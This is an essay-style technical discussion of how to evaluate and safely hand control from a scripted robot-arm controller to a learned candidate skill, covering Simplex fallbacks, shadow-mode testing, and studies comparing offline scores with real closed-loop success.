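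On a robot arm, $R$ is harder to find than a stopping distance, because it depends on every joint and on how the fingers hold the bracket. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, identify the recoverable region by proof. They look for a function of the state whose value the trusted controller can keep on the safe side of a threshold, and the states on that side form the region. Such a proof needs a model of the machine, and contact between a bracket and a fixture is hard to model.

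The script is also an awkward choice of trusted controller, because nobody has proved it safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance and relies on checks during operation instead. The company might also limit the script's fallback role to lifting the gripper clear and stopping. The script fails to place badly turned brackets, but a fallback doesn't have to place them, and engineers can verify a short retreat much more easily than a whole placement.

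A mechanical fault can make the fallback fail as well. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures may change how a system moves and stop the original Simplex design from working, and they propose a more robust version. If wear halved arm B's braking to 0.5 m/s², the gripper in the example would need about 20 mm to stop, so a script that took over at 13 mm would drive it into the fixture.

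### Why the hand-over is a hazard

When the candidate is promoted, the gripper is wherever the script has put it. If the candidate's target is 8 mm to the left, the arm must move 8 mm within one 50 ms step, a sudden speed of 0.16 m/s. The candidate's memory also contains a history that the script produced. Both problems may be brief, but an 8 mm jolt is enough to knock a bracket off the rim.

Sha and colleagues recognised that a new unit can behave erratically at first if it lacks information about the current state. Their replacement procedure has four stages:

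1. The system creates the new unit.
2. The new unit receives live inputs and computes outputs, which are "monitored but not used".
3. The system waits for those outputs to settle or fall into line with the old unit's.
4. It turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's output on.

The second stage is a brief shadow mode. Simplex uses it to prepare for a smooth switch, not to prove that the new controller is good. If several units have to change together, the system waits until all of them are steady, switches them simultaneously, and returns to the old ones if any switch fails. On arm B, the state mapping, the network and the action mapping would have to change together, because the action mapping would not work with the script's commands.

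Returning control to the script can be more dangerous than giving it to the candidate. While the candidate is in charge, the script runs as the silent controller, and it may have to take over in a state that it has never produced. For example, the candidate may be bringing a bracket in from the side when the switch occurs. If the script's next waypoint is directly above the fixture, the straight path to it passes through the fixture's wall. If the script is still at the stage before pickup, it opens the gripper and drops the bracket. The script's thousands of safe placements provide little evidence about the risk in either case.

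Engineers can avoid some of these problems by switching only when the gripper is empty and still above the feeder. That works for a planned change but not for an emergency, so they also need to rehearse the script's retreat from poses that the candidate is likely to reach. They should limit how fast the command can change after a switch. They should also prevent rapid switching back and forth, for example by having the script take over at 13 mm and keep control until the gripper has risen to 30 mm.

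### Control passed state by state

The candidate may not need to replace the script everywhere. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) gives an early example of a learner that gains control in some states while an existing controller keeps the rest. The paper calls the method reinforcement learning in shadow mode, but the learner acts during training whenever the switching rule selects it, so this isn't silent testing. The method also doesn't transfer a skill, because the learner starts from nothing and the task stays the same. However, the existing controller may use a different state space from the learner's, which would suit arm B's script.

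Their task takes place on a simulated 10-by-10-unit square. An agent starts at a random point in the left half and has to reach a random goal in the right half within 100 steps. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step. In 95% of cases, a straight-line obstacle lies at a random position. A move that would hit the obstacle leaves the agent where it was. The existing controller always steers the agent straight toward the goal, which is ideal when nothing is in the way, but the agent gets stuck when the obstacle blocks its path.

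Gassert and Althoff tested two switching rules. In the first, the learner outputs an extra number $g_t$ between 0 and 1 along with its action, and it gets control if that number exceeds a threshold $\eta$:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^C_t & \text{if } g_t > \eta,\\ a^I_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second rule uses the learner's estimate of $Q(s, a)$, the total reward that should follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It selects the action with the higher estimate:

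$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^C_t & \text{if } Q(s_t, a^C_t) > Q(s_t, a^I_t),\\ a^I_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The existing controller acts alone for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, so the learner encounters states near the goal that it would rarely reach by moving at random. Every training record must contain the action the agent carried out, whichever controller chose it.

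Gassert and Althoff also used two reward schemes. The sparse one gave 500 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The dense one added a reward for each move toward the goal and a penalty for each collision. In some runs, they subtracted a further penalty, $\lambda\lVert a^C_t - a^I_t\rVert$ with $\lambda = 2$, to keep the learner's actions close to the existing controller's. They used five random seeds and reported the average and the spread.

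| Method | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | Sparse | Learned nothing useful |
| Learner alone | Dense | Moved toward the goal but often failed to reach it precisely |
| Extra output | Sparse | Left everything to the existing controller |
| Extra output | Dense | Clearly better than the existing controller |
| Extra output with penalty | Sparse | Learned a good combined policy |
| $Q$ comparison | Sparse | Learned a good combined policy, but not quite as good as the best with the extra output |

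With both rules, the successful combined policies used the existing controller's action in over 90% of steps. In Gassert and Althoff's mapped example of the $Q$ rule, the learner takes over mainly behind the obstacle, and the existing controller can resume once the way is clear. The company would want a similar division of work on arm B, with the script placing ordinary brackets and the candidate handling the turned ones.

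The collapse under sparse reward probably happens because the learner easily learns early on to hand over control every time. An untrained learner that keeps control wanders and loses a point at every step, up to 100, while one that hands control to the existing controller usually reaches the goal when the path is open and collects 500. A learner that never acts can't discover a way around the obstacle. The penalty may help because it pulls the learner's own actions toward sensible ones, so the learner loses less reward when it takes control. On arm B, a candidate that learned in this way and was rewarded only for finished placements might leave every bracket to the script, achieving a respectable success rate while contributing nothing.

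Gassert and Althoff conclude that their algorithm is ready for use on a wide variety of systems. Their experiment doesn't support that, because it uses a simulated point with no delay or momentum, and a collision lowers the reward by at most two. The switching rules also compare expected reward, whereas Simplex checks whether the fallback can recover. If $Q$ is too high for an action the learner has never tried, the second rule selects that action, and a real arm might be damaged before $Q$ is corrected. The company could combine the two ideas by using $Q$ to choose between the controllers' commands, but only among those that keep the arm in $R$.

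### Tesla's evidence for European regulators

Tesla's case for bringing its driver-assistance system to Europe rests mainly on driving in which the system acts. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of eight studies, supports a request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. None of the studies uses shadow-mode data, despite Tesla's statements about shadow mode in earlier years. Trained operators also drove nearly two million miles by hand in Europe, but Tesla presents those miles as training data, not as a silent test.

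The largest study compares collision rates in North America from January to October 2025. Tesla separates the miles by type of road and by whether the system or a person was driving, and counts a collision against the system if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds. Over about 1.9 billion miles with the system engaged, collisions that set off airbags or similar restraints were 40–69% less frequent, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

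The advantage is smaller against European drivers, who have fewer collisions, and it disappears on highways. There, the system's North American rate was 0.118 serious collisions per million miles, compared with 0.117 for European drivers of Teslas with active safety features.

In Europe, trained operators drove with the system engaged for 993,940 miles by one of the dashboard's counts and over 793,000 by another. Tesla reports no collisions due to the system's performance. European drivers in the same comparison group would have only about one collision of any severity over the larger mileage, so this result can't show that the system is safer. Tesla also had the system drive fixed routes in six cities that it had not trained on, and counted a failure whenever the safety driver had to intervene at a predefined feature such as a roundabout. Across more than 230,000 of these tests, there were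 no safety-critical events. The pass rate was 99.2% at intersections and 92.9% at stop signs.

Tesla acknowledges a serious weakness in its fleet-wide comparisons, which don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Any of these may influence when drivers engage the system. Tesla therefore describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates from a randomised experiment. The fixed routes only partly address this weakness.

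The same selection effect could reverse a result on arm B. Suppose operators choose which controller handles each bracket and give the candidate mostly easy ones:

| | Jams on straight brackets | Jams on turned brackets | Share of turned brackets | Overall jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Script | 0.5% | 15% | 40% | 6.3% |

The candidate is worse on both kinds of bracket but appears more than twice as good overall. Unlike Tesla, the company can easily fix this by having a computer assign each bracket at random.

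The collision rates also measure the system and its driver together. Tesla argues that this is the right measure because the driver's supervision is part of the design. But such a result supports continued supervision, not its removal. If an operator prevents six jams during a trial on arm B, engineers should count all six as failures of the candidate when deciding whether it can work alone.

### The reply from the silent-testing side

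Defenders of shadow-mode testing can accept all the faults described above and still object that live trials produce too little evidence for the time and supervision they require. If each supervised placement takes two minutes, including resetting the fixture, an eight-hour shift yields 240 cases. Arm B's shadow log gains twelve times as many in a day, with no one at the stop button. Detecting rare failures requires far larger samples than a supervised trial can supply.

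Published robot trials are often smaller still. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who call physical experiments "valuable and expensive", ran their pancake policies only 17 to 23 times each. In a shirt-folding task, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but the result depended heavily on how the shirt lay at the start. Both policies always succeeded from three of the starting positions and mostly failed from another. If the worse policy had happened to get more of the easy positions, it could have scored higher.

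Trial results may not last, either. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, one of the shirt policies went from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8, with the same starting positions. A company that had promoted the policy on the first result would have been misled. Shadow mode can continue for weeks, through changes of light, staff and suppliers. But Kress-Gazit and colleagues discovered the drop by running the policy on the robot, and a shadow-mode log might have shown only that its commands had changed.

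Live trials also need a person to judge them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup back on the table and tip it over. Two of them considered the run a failure and the third a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria in advance, alternating the policies within one session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. These precautions make a trial fairer but take more work.

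Live trials are also riskier. A sign error in the action mapping would move the robot in the wrong direction, whereas in shadow mode it would only show up in the log. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm, but it would still be careless to find the error this way when a silent run would have revealed it in the first few placements. Even Simplex monitors a new unit's output before using it.

Without putting the untested candidate in control, engineers can still test for some of the faults that appear only when the arm moves. They can have the script's motion controller lift a bracket at 3 m/s² to see whether it slips, carry the heaviest bracket at full speed, and press against a force gauge. These tests measure the arm and its gripper under known commands. They can't reproduce the growing swing, which requires the candidate to respond to the results of its own late corrections. They also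 can't show whether the operator will keep reaching into the fixture once the pause is gone.

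## Does silent agreement predict success in control?

In shadow mode, engineers score the candidate on the states that the incumbent script visits ($d_I$), but in control the candidate must act on the states that it produces itself ($d_C$). Some people would promote a skill for matching the incumbent because they expect a good score on the first set of states to carry over to the second, while others doubt this and want a simulation or a live trial first. Researchers have tested this by scoring many policies offline, letting the same policies act, and checking whether the policies with better scores also performed better.

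### How one wrong command can become many

Suppose the candidate commands a wrong movement in 1% of the states that the script visits, at random, and a placement takes 100 steps. The shadow log then contains one wrong command per placement on average. In control, the number depends on what the candidate does after a mistake. If it recovers completely by the next step, the expected number is still 1. But suppose the first mistake takes the gripper somewhere unlike anything in the training data, and every later command is wrong too. Step $t$ is then correct only if the candidate has made no mistake up to that point, so the expected number of wrong steps is

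$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

If the candidate instead has a 20% chance of recovering at each step after a mistake, the expected number is about 4.6. The shadow log would look the same in all three cases.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ is in control for $T$ steps. If the candidate departs from the incumbent's choice with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the incumbent visits, then

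$$J(\pi_C) \le J(\pi_I) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The chance that the candidate has departed at least once by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. Until it departs, its cost equals the incumbent's, and after that each step can cost at most 1 more. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of $t\varepsilon$ over all $T$ steps, which is about $T^2\varepsilon/2$ and within the limit.

The bound guarantees nothing in the example, because $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100 and 100 steps can't include more than 100 wrong ones. With a 0.1% error rate, the bound is 10, and the case without recovery gives 4.9 wrong steps. Doubling the placement to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps without recovery, to 18.8, but only doubles it with full recovery, from 0.1 to 0.2. A high match rate is therefore more reassuring for a short task than for a long one.

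The bound describes the worst case, so errors won't necessarily multiply. It also counts any departure from the incumbent as an error, which suits a choice between a few options better than control of an arm, because the script and the candidate will almost never command exactly the same velocity. Counting only differences outside the tolerance would miss small ones that add up, as in the earlier examples.

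### Where errors grow and where they fade

How far an error spreads depends on the arm, the task and the candidate's response. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At a given state, the simulator adds a small error to the direction or distance of one movement, about as large as the policy's usual prediction error. It then continues in one of two ways. It either plays the remaining actions unchanged or has the policy compute new ones from the disturbed state. If $\Delta_j$ is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs after $j$ steps, Goyal fits

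$$\log \Delta_j \approx \alpha + \lambda j.$$

The error grows if $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The factor $e^{\lambda}$ corresponds to $L$, the growth per step in the earlier discussion of state mappings.

When the remaining actions played out unchanged, the error growth rate $\lambda$ was too small or too uncertain to classify in most states. In the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank. Letting the policy respond rarely turned clear growth into clear decay. In recorded human demonstrations with the actions played out unchanged, the median $\lambda$ was 0.009 for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut over a peg. At those rates, an error would grow by 24% and 50%, respectively, over 24 steps.

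That is much milder than one mistake ruining everything after it, but it is not recovery. Goyal also found that growth tends to come in the first few steps after the disturbance, so a short measurement can overestimate how far an error will spread.

Engineers could measure the first kind of growth on arm B without the candidate, by adding 1 mm to one of the script's movements and replaying the rest. A shadow run can't measure the second kind.

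### Driving programs with similar errors and different results

In an early study of this question, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. At several points during training, the researchers measured each network's steering error on recordings of an automated expert, then had it drive 25 trips in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. Among the half of the results with the lowest errors, the absolute correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

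Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

Offline error predicted success much better when the recordings were changed. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the expert's steering included deliberate disturbances. It reached 0.77 when the recordings also included images from cameras facing 30° to the left and right, which resemble what the car would see after turning off its path. Ordinary shadow mode supplies only views along the script's path. These results support also testing arm B's candidate on pictures taken from positions around that path, as suggested earlier for checking its corrections.

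Changing the formula helped somewhat less, with the average absolute error having a correlation of 0.61 on the basic recordings. Codevilla and colleagues also tried weighting errors by speed and adding up signed errors over successive steps, much like the sum $D$ proposed for arm B, but neither improved on 0.61. $D$ is still useful for finding a steady bias, but this result gives no reason to think a low $D$ predicts success.

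The 2018 networks only steered, while the expert's program controlled the speed. Researchers now have better driving programs and better offline scores. The NAVSIM benchmark, for example, scores a program's four-second plan for collisions, progress and similar qualities while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first stage of pseudo-simulation scores plans in much the same way. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, a program drives 220 short routes in a simulator where other road users react.

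In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 programs, eight of which had scores on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best collision score of the eight, but according to the study it lost points for caution on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly. The collision score alone had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for the progress score.

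The comparison covers only eight programs, which differ widely in quality. Both benchmarks put the same three programs last, in the same order. Among the other five, the rank correlation between the published scores is only 0.6, and a company choosing between two good candidates would be choosing from these five.

NAVSIM's score is also quite different from action match, because it is based on the simulated results of the plan. The older measure, average distance from the human driver's path, was a much worse predictor of driving score. Of seven programs, the one closest to the human had the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, although their seven published pairs of scores give about −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with only seven programs, neither figure is distinguishable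 from zero. Distance from the human's path was also almost useless in the pseudo-simulation study by Cao and colleagues described earlier. On this evidence, simulating even a few seconds of a plan's consequences improves the forecast considerably.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driving research up to June 2026, likewise concludes that distance from a recorded path is by itself limited evidence of safe driving.

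### Commands or positions

The same difference between two commands can matter a lot or very little, depending on what the machine is doing. Take a car with 2.9 m between its axles and a steering error of 0.02 radians. In a simple model of a turning car, the sideways error after $t$ seconds at speed $v$ is roughly

$$\frac{v^2}{2.9}\times 0.02 \times \frac{t^2}{2}.$$

After two seconds, that comes to 1.4 m at 10 m/s but 12 cm at 3 m/s. An offline score based on steering angles is the same in both cases.

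In *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026) use a model of the car's motion to convert a program's steering, throttle and brake commands into future positions, or *waypoints*. They then measure the error between these waypoints and the positions the recorded car reached. They report that this error tracks driving results more closely than an error in the commands does.

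They also trained the programs with the new score, so part of the benefit could come from better training. The result fits the advice to convert both of arm B's commands into gripper movements before comparing them. It fits less well with the 2018 finding that weighting by speed didn't help, although the motion model accounts for more than speed.

People's reactions can widen the gap further. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied home robots that predict what a person will need done and do it unasked. Earlier researchers had scored such robots on fixed recordings of people's routines. When a simulated person could adapt to the robot's actions, the earlier methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. A language model simulated the person, so the effects may differ in size in real homes.

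### Four policies on a low-cost arm

Studies on physical arms are closer to the company's problem. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to pick up a green ball from beside two red ones and drop it in a basket, using an inexpensive arm, the SO-101. The policies learned from between 12 and 200 human demonstrations. Of the four, ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, Diffusion Policy produces a chunk by gradually refining random noise, and SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ are pretrained models that can also take language instructions.

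Cowling scored 82 trained versions on 25 demonstrations kept out of training. The score, called action error, is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint commands over the steps the robot would carry out before computing new commands. The same versions then controlled the arm in 930 trials, each starting from rest with the ball at one of ten positions.

The table gives rank correlations between action error and success. For a good offline score, the correlation would be close to −1. Diffusion Policy has two rows because Cowling trained it once on the original demonstrations and once on copies without the idle seconds at the start.

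| Policy | All versions | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Versions trained on the same demonstrations | Trials in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

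More demonstrations both lower action error and raise success, and the second column shows that this alone would produce nearly the same correlations as in the first column, where they look strongest for ACT. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not reliably predict which would do better. Each version had only about ten trials, so this comparison may have missed some real differences.

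Comparing different types of policy by their error was misleading. Among those trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy in its original form had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. This is partly due to the scoring, because errors grow with distance into the future, and ACT's score covers 100 steps while Diffusion Policy's covers 24.

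SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ allow a fairer comparison because both action errors are measured over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. The difference came almost entirely from SmolVLA trials in which the arm never left its resting position. When the arm moved, the two models succeeded about equally often, in 71% and 73% of trials. Across all versions of SmolVLA, action error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success in trials where the arm moved.

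Demonstrations don't contain failures to start, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. A policy that never starts even matches the demonstrator during the initial wait, when holding still is the correct prediction. When Cowling removed the idle seconds from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Its action error on held-out demonstrations rose slightly, but those recordings no longer included idle seconds either, so the errors before and after aren't strictly comparable.

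Lighting also contributed, because the trials took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. The original Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 trials, compared with 16 of 50 in a brighter test. A live shadow run would at least have used the dimmer light.

The same fault could easily go unnoticed on arm B. When a bracket arrives, the script starts to move and the candidate commands no movement. One step later the camera shows a moving gripper, and from then on the candidate agrees with the script. Over a 100-step placement, the candidate would match the script 99% of the time, even though it might never move the arm if it were in control. Cowling proposes giving the policy only images of the arm at rest and checking whether its actions would move the arm within the first second. The company could run this test silently, and it should count the start of each placement among the critical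 phases in its promotion rule.

Cowling's results also show that *validation loss*, the quantity a network minimises in training, measured on held-out data, can be a poor guide to action error. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this loss measures how well the network repairs deliberately corrupted actions, not how good its final actions are. During training, it rose to two to five times its early value, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Engineers should therefore score the command the candidate would send to arm B.

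### Sixty-seven measures for one connector

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, on a task more like placing brackets. An arm with a five-fingered hand unplugs a network cable from one socket and plugs it into another. They trained 281 policies of seven types and ran about 1,700 trials on the real robot. For each policy tested, they also computed 67 offline measures on recordings kept out of its training. These included validation loss, several kinds of distance from the demonstrated actions, the policy's uncertainty and the smoothness of its predicted path.

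With 67 measures, some will correlate with success by chance. Abbas and colleagues therefore accepted a correlation only if it remained significant after correction for the number of tests, covered at least ten policies, and kept its sign when they left out any one policy. Five measures passed, and only for 21 versions of one type of policy, on the insertion half of the task. Their correlations with insertion success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. For the same 21 versions, the correlation for validation loss was +0.08.

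All five measures describe how fast, long or jerky the policy's predicted path is, and they overlap so much that they amount to a single smoothness score. Policies with jittery predictions tended to hover near the socket and misalign the plug. None of the measures of distance from the demonstrated actions passed. In these recordings, the steadiness of a policy's predictions was therefore more informative than their closeness to the demonstrator's actions.

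This score is easy to compute from arm B's shadow log. But a candidate that barely moves would also score well, so the score is mainly useful for ranking versions that engineers already know will start and reach the fixture.

No measure predicted whether the hand would pull the plug out of the first socket. Abbas and colleagues suggest that these failures begin at first contact, which a recording can't reproduce. No measure worked across policies with different inputs, either. That is a serious gap for transferred skills, because choices about inputs and outputs had some of the largest effects on real success, and engineers make similar choices when they design state and action mappings. For one policy, describing the scene relative to the robot's base instead of its moving camera raised successful pulls from 20% to 100%. For another, commanding absolute positions instead of changes in position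 raised successful insertions from 30% to 100%.

### Scoring only the critical moments

An average over a whole placement gives most of its weight to movement through free air. Suppose candidate P is 1 mm off for 90 steps in free air and 1.5 mm off for the last 10 steps at the fixture. Candidate Q is 3 mm off in free air and 0.3 mm off at the fixture. Their mean squared errors are

$$\frac{90\times 1^2 + 10\times 1.5^2}{100} \approx 1.1, \qquad \frac{90\times 3^2 + 10\times 0.3^2}{100} \approx 8.1.$$

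P's average is much better than Q's. But the fixture's margin is 0.5 mm, so P's error there is large enough to cause a jam, while Q's isn't.

In *Critical Interval MSE* (mean squared error), Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a score that ignores the free-air part.

1. An AI agent that can interpret images watches each held-out demonstration and marks the critical intervals. These are the periods when the gripper handles an object on purpose, works precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky.
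2. The policy computes a chunk of actions for each recorded observation, in order.
3. A program combines these chunks in the way the robot would. If the robot averages the overlapping parts of successive chunks, the program does the same.
4. The program compares the predicted and demonstrated actions while allowing small differences in timing.
5. It discards everything outside the critical intervals and takes the median of the remaining errors.

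For step 4, let $\hat a_{t,p}$ be the $p$-th action in the policy's combined chunk at time $t$, and $a_{t,q}$ the $q$-th demonstrated action from the same moment. The error is

$$\ell_t = \min_{P}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert \hat a_{t,p} - a_{t,q}\rVert^2.$$

Here $P$ is a pairing of the two sequences that keeps both in order and never matches actions more than $w$ steps apart. The simulated tests used $w = 1$. With this setting, a policy's score drops only slightly if it closes the gripper one step later than the demonstrator, but a policy that closes it ten steps late still scores poorly.

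Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 policies and 49 simulated tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary mean squared error. Among versions that differed only in the amount of training data, higher ordinary error went with higher success (a correlation of +0.90), while the new score's correlation was −0.70. Among three network designs, the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 26 percentage points below the best. The new score ranked the most successful policy first in all six groups tested.

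Each of those groups contained only three to six policies, and a random ordering of three would be perfect one time in six. The score was also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where its rank correlation was −0.69, though the correlation for ordinary error was much weaker, at −0.36. Huang and colleagues report consistent results for four tasks on a real Franka arm, and they don't present the score as a replacement for trials.

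On arm B, engineers know where the fixture is, so they can mark the critical steps without an AI agent, as in the promotion rule proposed earlier. They shouldn't copy the use of the median, however. It helps rank policies because a few odd frames can't distort it, but for the same reason it would hide one hard push into the fixture.

### A setting that recordings did predict

Offline scores did much better in the study by Yang and colleagues mentioned at the start, which used recorded demonstrations to determine how stiffly an arm's controller should follow a policy. The method compares the policy's predicted actions with what the demonstrators did. If the policy's strongest actions demand 1.2 times the demonstrators' effort, measured at the 90th percentile, scaling the actions to match would take a factor of $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The method multiplies the controller's stiffness by the square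 of that factor, about 0.69, and leaves the actions unchanged. A similar limit applies to energy, and the stricter of the two determines the stiffness.

To check whether recordings were good enough for this, Yang and colleagues also ran the policies in simulation five times per task and calculated the stiffness from the states the policies themselves reached.

| Set of simulated tasks | Stiffness multiplier from recordings | Multiplier from closed-loop runs | Success with each |
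|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0% and 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4% and 86.3% |
| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3% and 88.1% |

The paper describes the two multipliers as within 0.05 of each other. This is true of two sets, but the difference in the third is slightly larger, at 0.053. Average success was practically the same, at 87.9% and 88.0%.

A single setting is much easier to predict than success on a task. The multiplier summarises how forceful the policy's actions are over thousands of frames, so it doesn't depend on whether the policy turns the bracket the right way at one particular moment. An error in the multiplier also has little effect. On the Goal tasks, a difference of 0.053 changed success by less than one percentage point. Success on a task can depend on a single command, because one failed grasp ends the attempt however good the other actions are.

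Yang and colleagues then used the method on a real arm, where successes with Diffusion Policy rose from 20 to 29 out of 40 trials across four tasks. They had to run those trials to learn this. The company could similarly use arm B's shadow log to choose a speed limit or a stiffness for the candidate before its first live trial.

### Reading arm B's log

For the placing skill, the size of the candidate's errors near the fixture, converted into gripper movement and compared between versions of the same candidate, is the score most likely to be informative. A separate check has to confirm that the candidate would start at all. Adding pictures taken off the script's path, or simulating a few seconds from each logged state (see the section on simulation), should improve the forecast further. The overall match rate is the easiest score to compute but the least trustworthy, because it includes long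 stretches in which an error hardly matters and counts different but equally good movements as mistakes.

If a new version of the candidate disagrees with the script far more than the last one did, something has probably gone wrong, and engineers can look for the fault before any trial. Cowling recommends held-out error for this purpose because broken training runs stand out on it. A fall in agreement from 97% to 60% after a change to the state mapping would be good evidence of a fault, but a rise from 97% to 98% would be very weak evidence that the candidate had improved.

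Applying these results to shadow-mode testing of transferred skills requires some extrapolation. The manipulation studies scored policies mostly on recordings of people controlling the robot, and the driving studies used recorded or simulated drives. None of them ran a policy silently alongside a working controller on a live robot or vehicle and then compared the results with the policy's later success in control. They also mostly tested policies on the kind of robot that supplied the training data, with no translation between state spaces.

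A transferred skill could well be harder to judge. If the mapping is off by 2 mm, the candidate may be unable to correct the error because every observation it receives contains it.

The company also can't use a correlation across many policies to decide what score is good enough for one. To find a threshold, it could save six versions of the candidate, score them all in shadow mode, and then give each 40 supervised placements. At two minutes per placement, the trial would take one eight-hour shift. With 40 placements, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the trial would confirm only large differences between versions. The company would also have to let six unproven versions move the arm to find out whether the shadow score can be trusted.

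## Is the incumbent the right standard of comparison?

Even if agreement in the shadow log carried over perfectly to control, the company would learn only that the candidate behaves like the script. But the company wants a new skill because the script jams on turned brackets.

### Four cases of match and mismatch

On any one bracket, the two controllers can be alike or different, and right or wrong.

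| Case | Example on arm B | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Both right and alike | Both lower a straight bracket from above | High |
| Both right but different | The script lowers the bracket from above, and the candidate slides it in from the side | Low |
| Both wrong and alike | Both lower a turned bracket without rotating it, and it would jam either way | High |
| One wrong | Only the candidate rotates a turned bracket, or only the candidate drops a straight one | Low |

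A promotion decision depends on distinguishing cases where both controllers succeed from cases where both fail, and harmless differences from mistakes. The match score doesn't make either distinction, and when one controller is wrong, it doesn't show which one.

Suppose the script places 940 of 1,000 brackets and jams on the other 60, which are all turned. Three candidates run silently beside it.

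| Candidate | Match rate | Success rate in control |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the script on every bracket | 100% | 94% |
| Copies it on the 940 and correctly rotates the 60 | 94% | 100% |
| Copies it on the 60 jams and on 880 others, and drops the remaining 60 | 94% | 88% |

The best and worst candidates have the same match rate, and the candidate that changes nothing has the highest. If matching commands lead to the same result, a candidate that matches the script on a share $M$ of brackets can have a success rate at most $1-M$ above or below the script's. A strict match requirement therefore limits possible improvement as much as possible harm. In Gassert and Althoff's experiment, a learner that got stuck behind the obstacle as the existing controller did would have had a perfect score.

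Shared errors are also more common than they would be by chance. If each controller failed independently on 5% of brackets, both would fail on only 0.25% of them. But both use the same camera, and if its mount slips by 2 mm, both will aim 2 mm off on every bracket.

Arm B's log also records whether each bracket ended up in the fixture, which separates shared successes from most shared failures. It helps less with mismatches because it shows only the script's result. The best candidate's mismatches all occur on brackets that jammed, and the worst candidate's all occur on brackets that the script placed, so engineers could tell these two apart. But a candidate that rotated the turned brackets the wrong way would produce the same pattern as the best one.

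### Several right ways to move

Huang and colleagues use a robot that moves a bottle to show how two different actions can both be right. The gripper has to line up precisely with the bottle's mouth to grasp it. After that, it can move sideways at once or lift the bottle higher first. A policy deviates disproportionately from the demonstration in this second part, where the difference hardly affects success.

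Similarity to recorded actions can be a weak predictor of a policy's success on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports results from a study called SIMPLER, which covered six versions of policies for a Google robot. Similarity to recorded actions had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success, while success in a simulation with realistic images had a correlation of 0.924.

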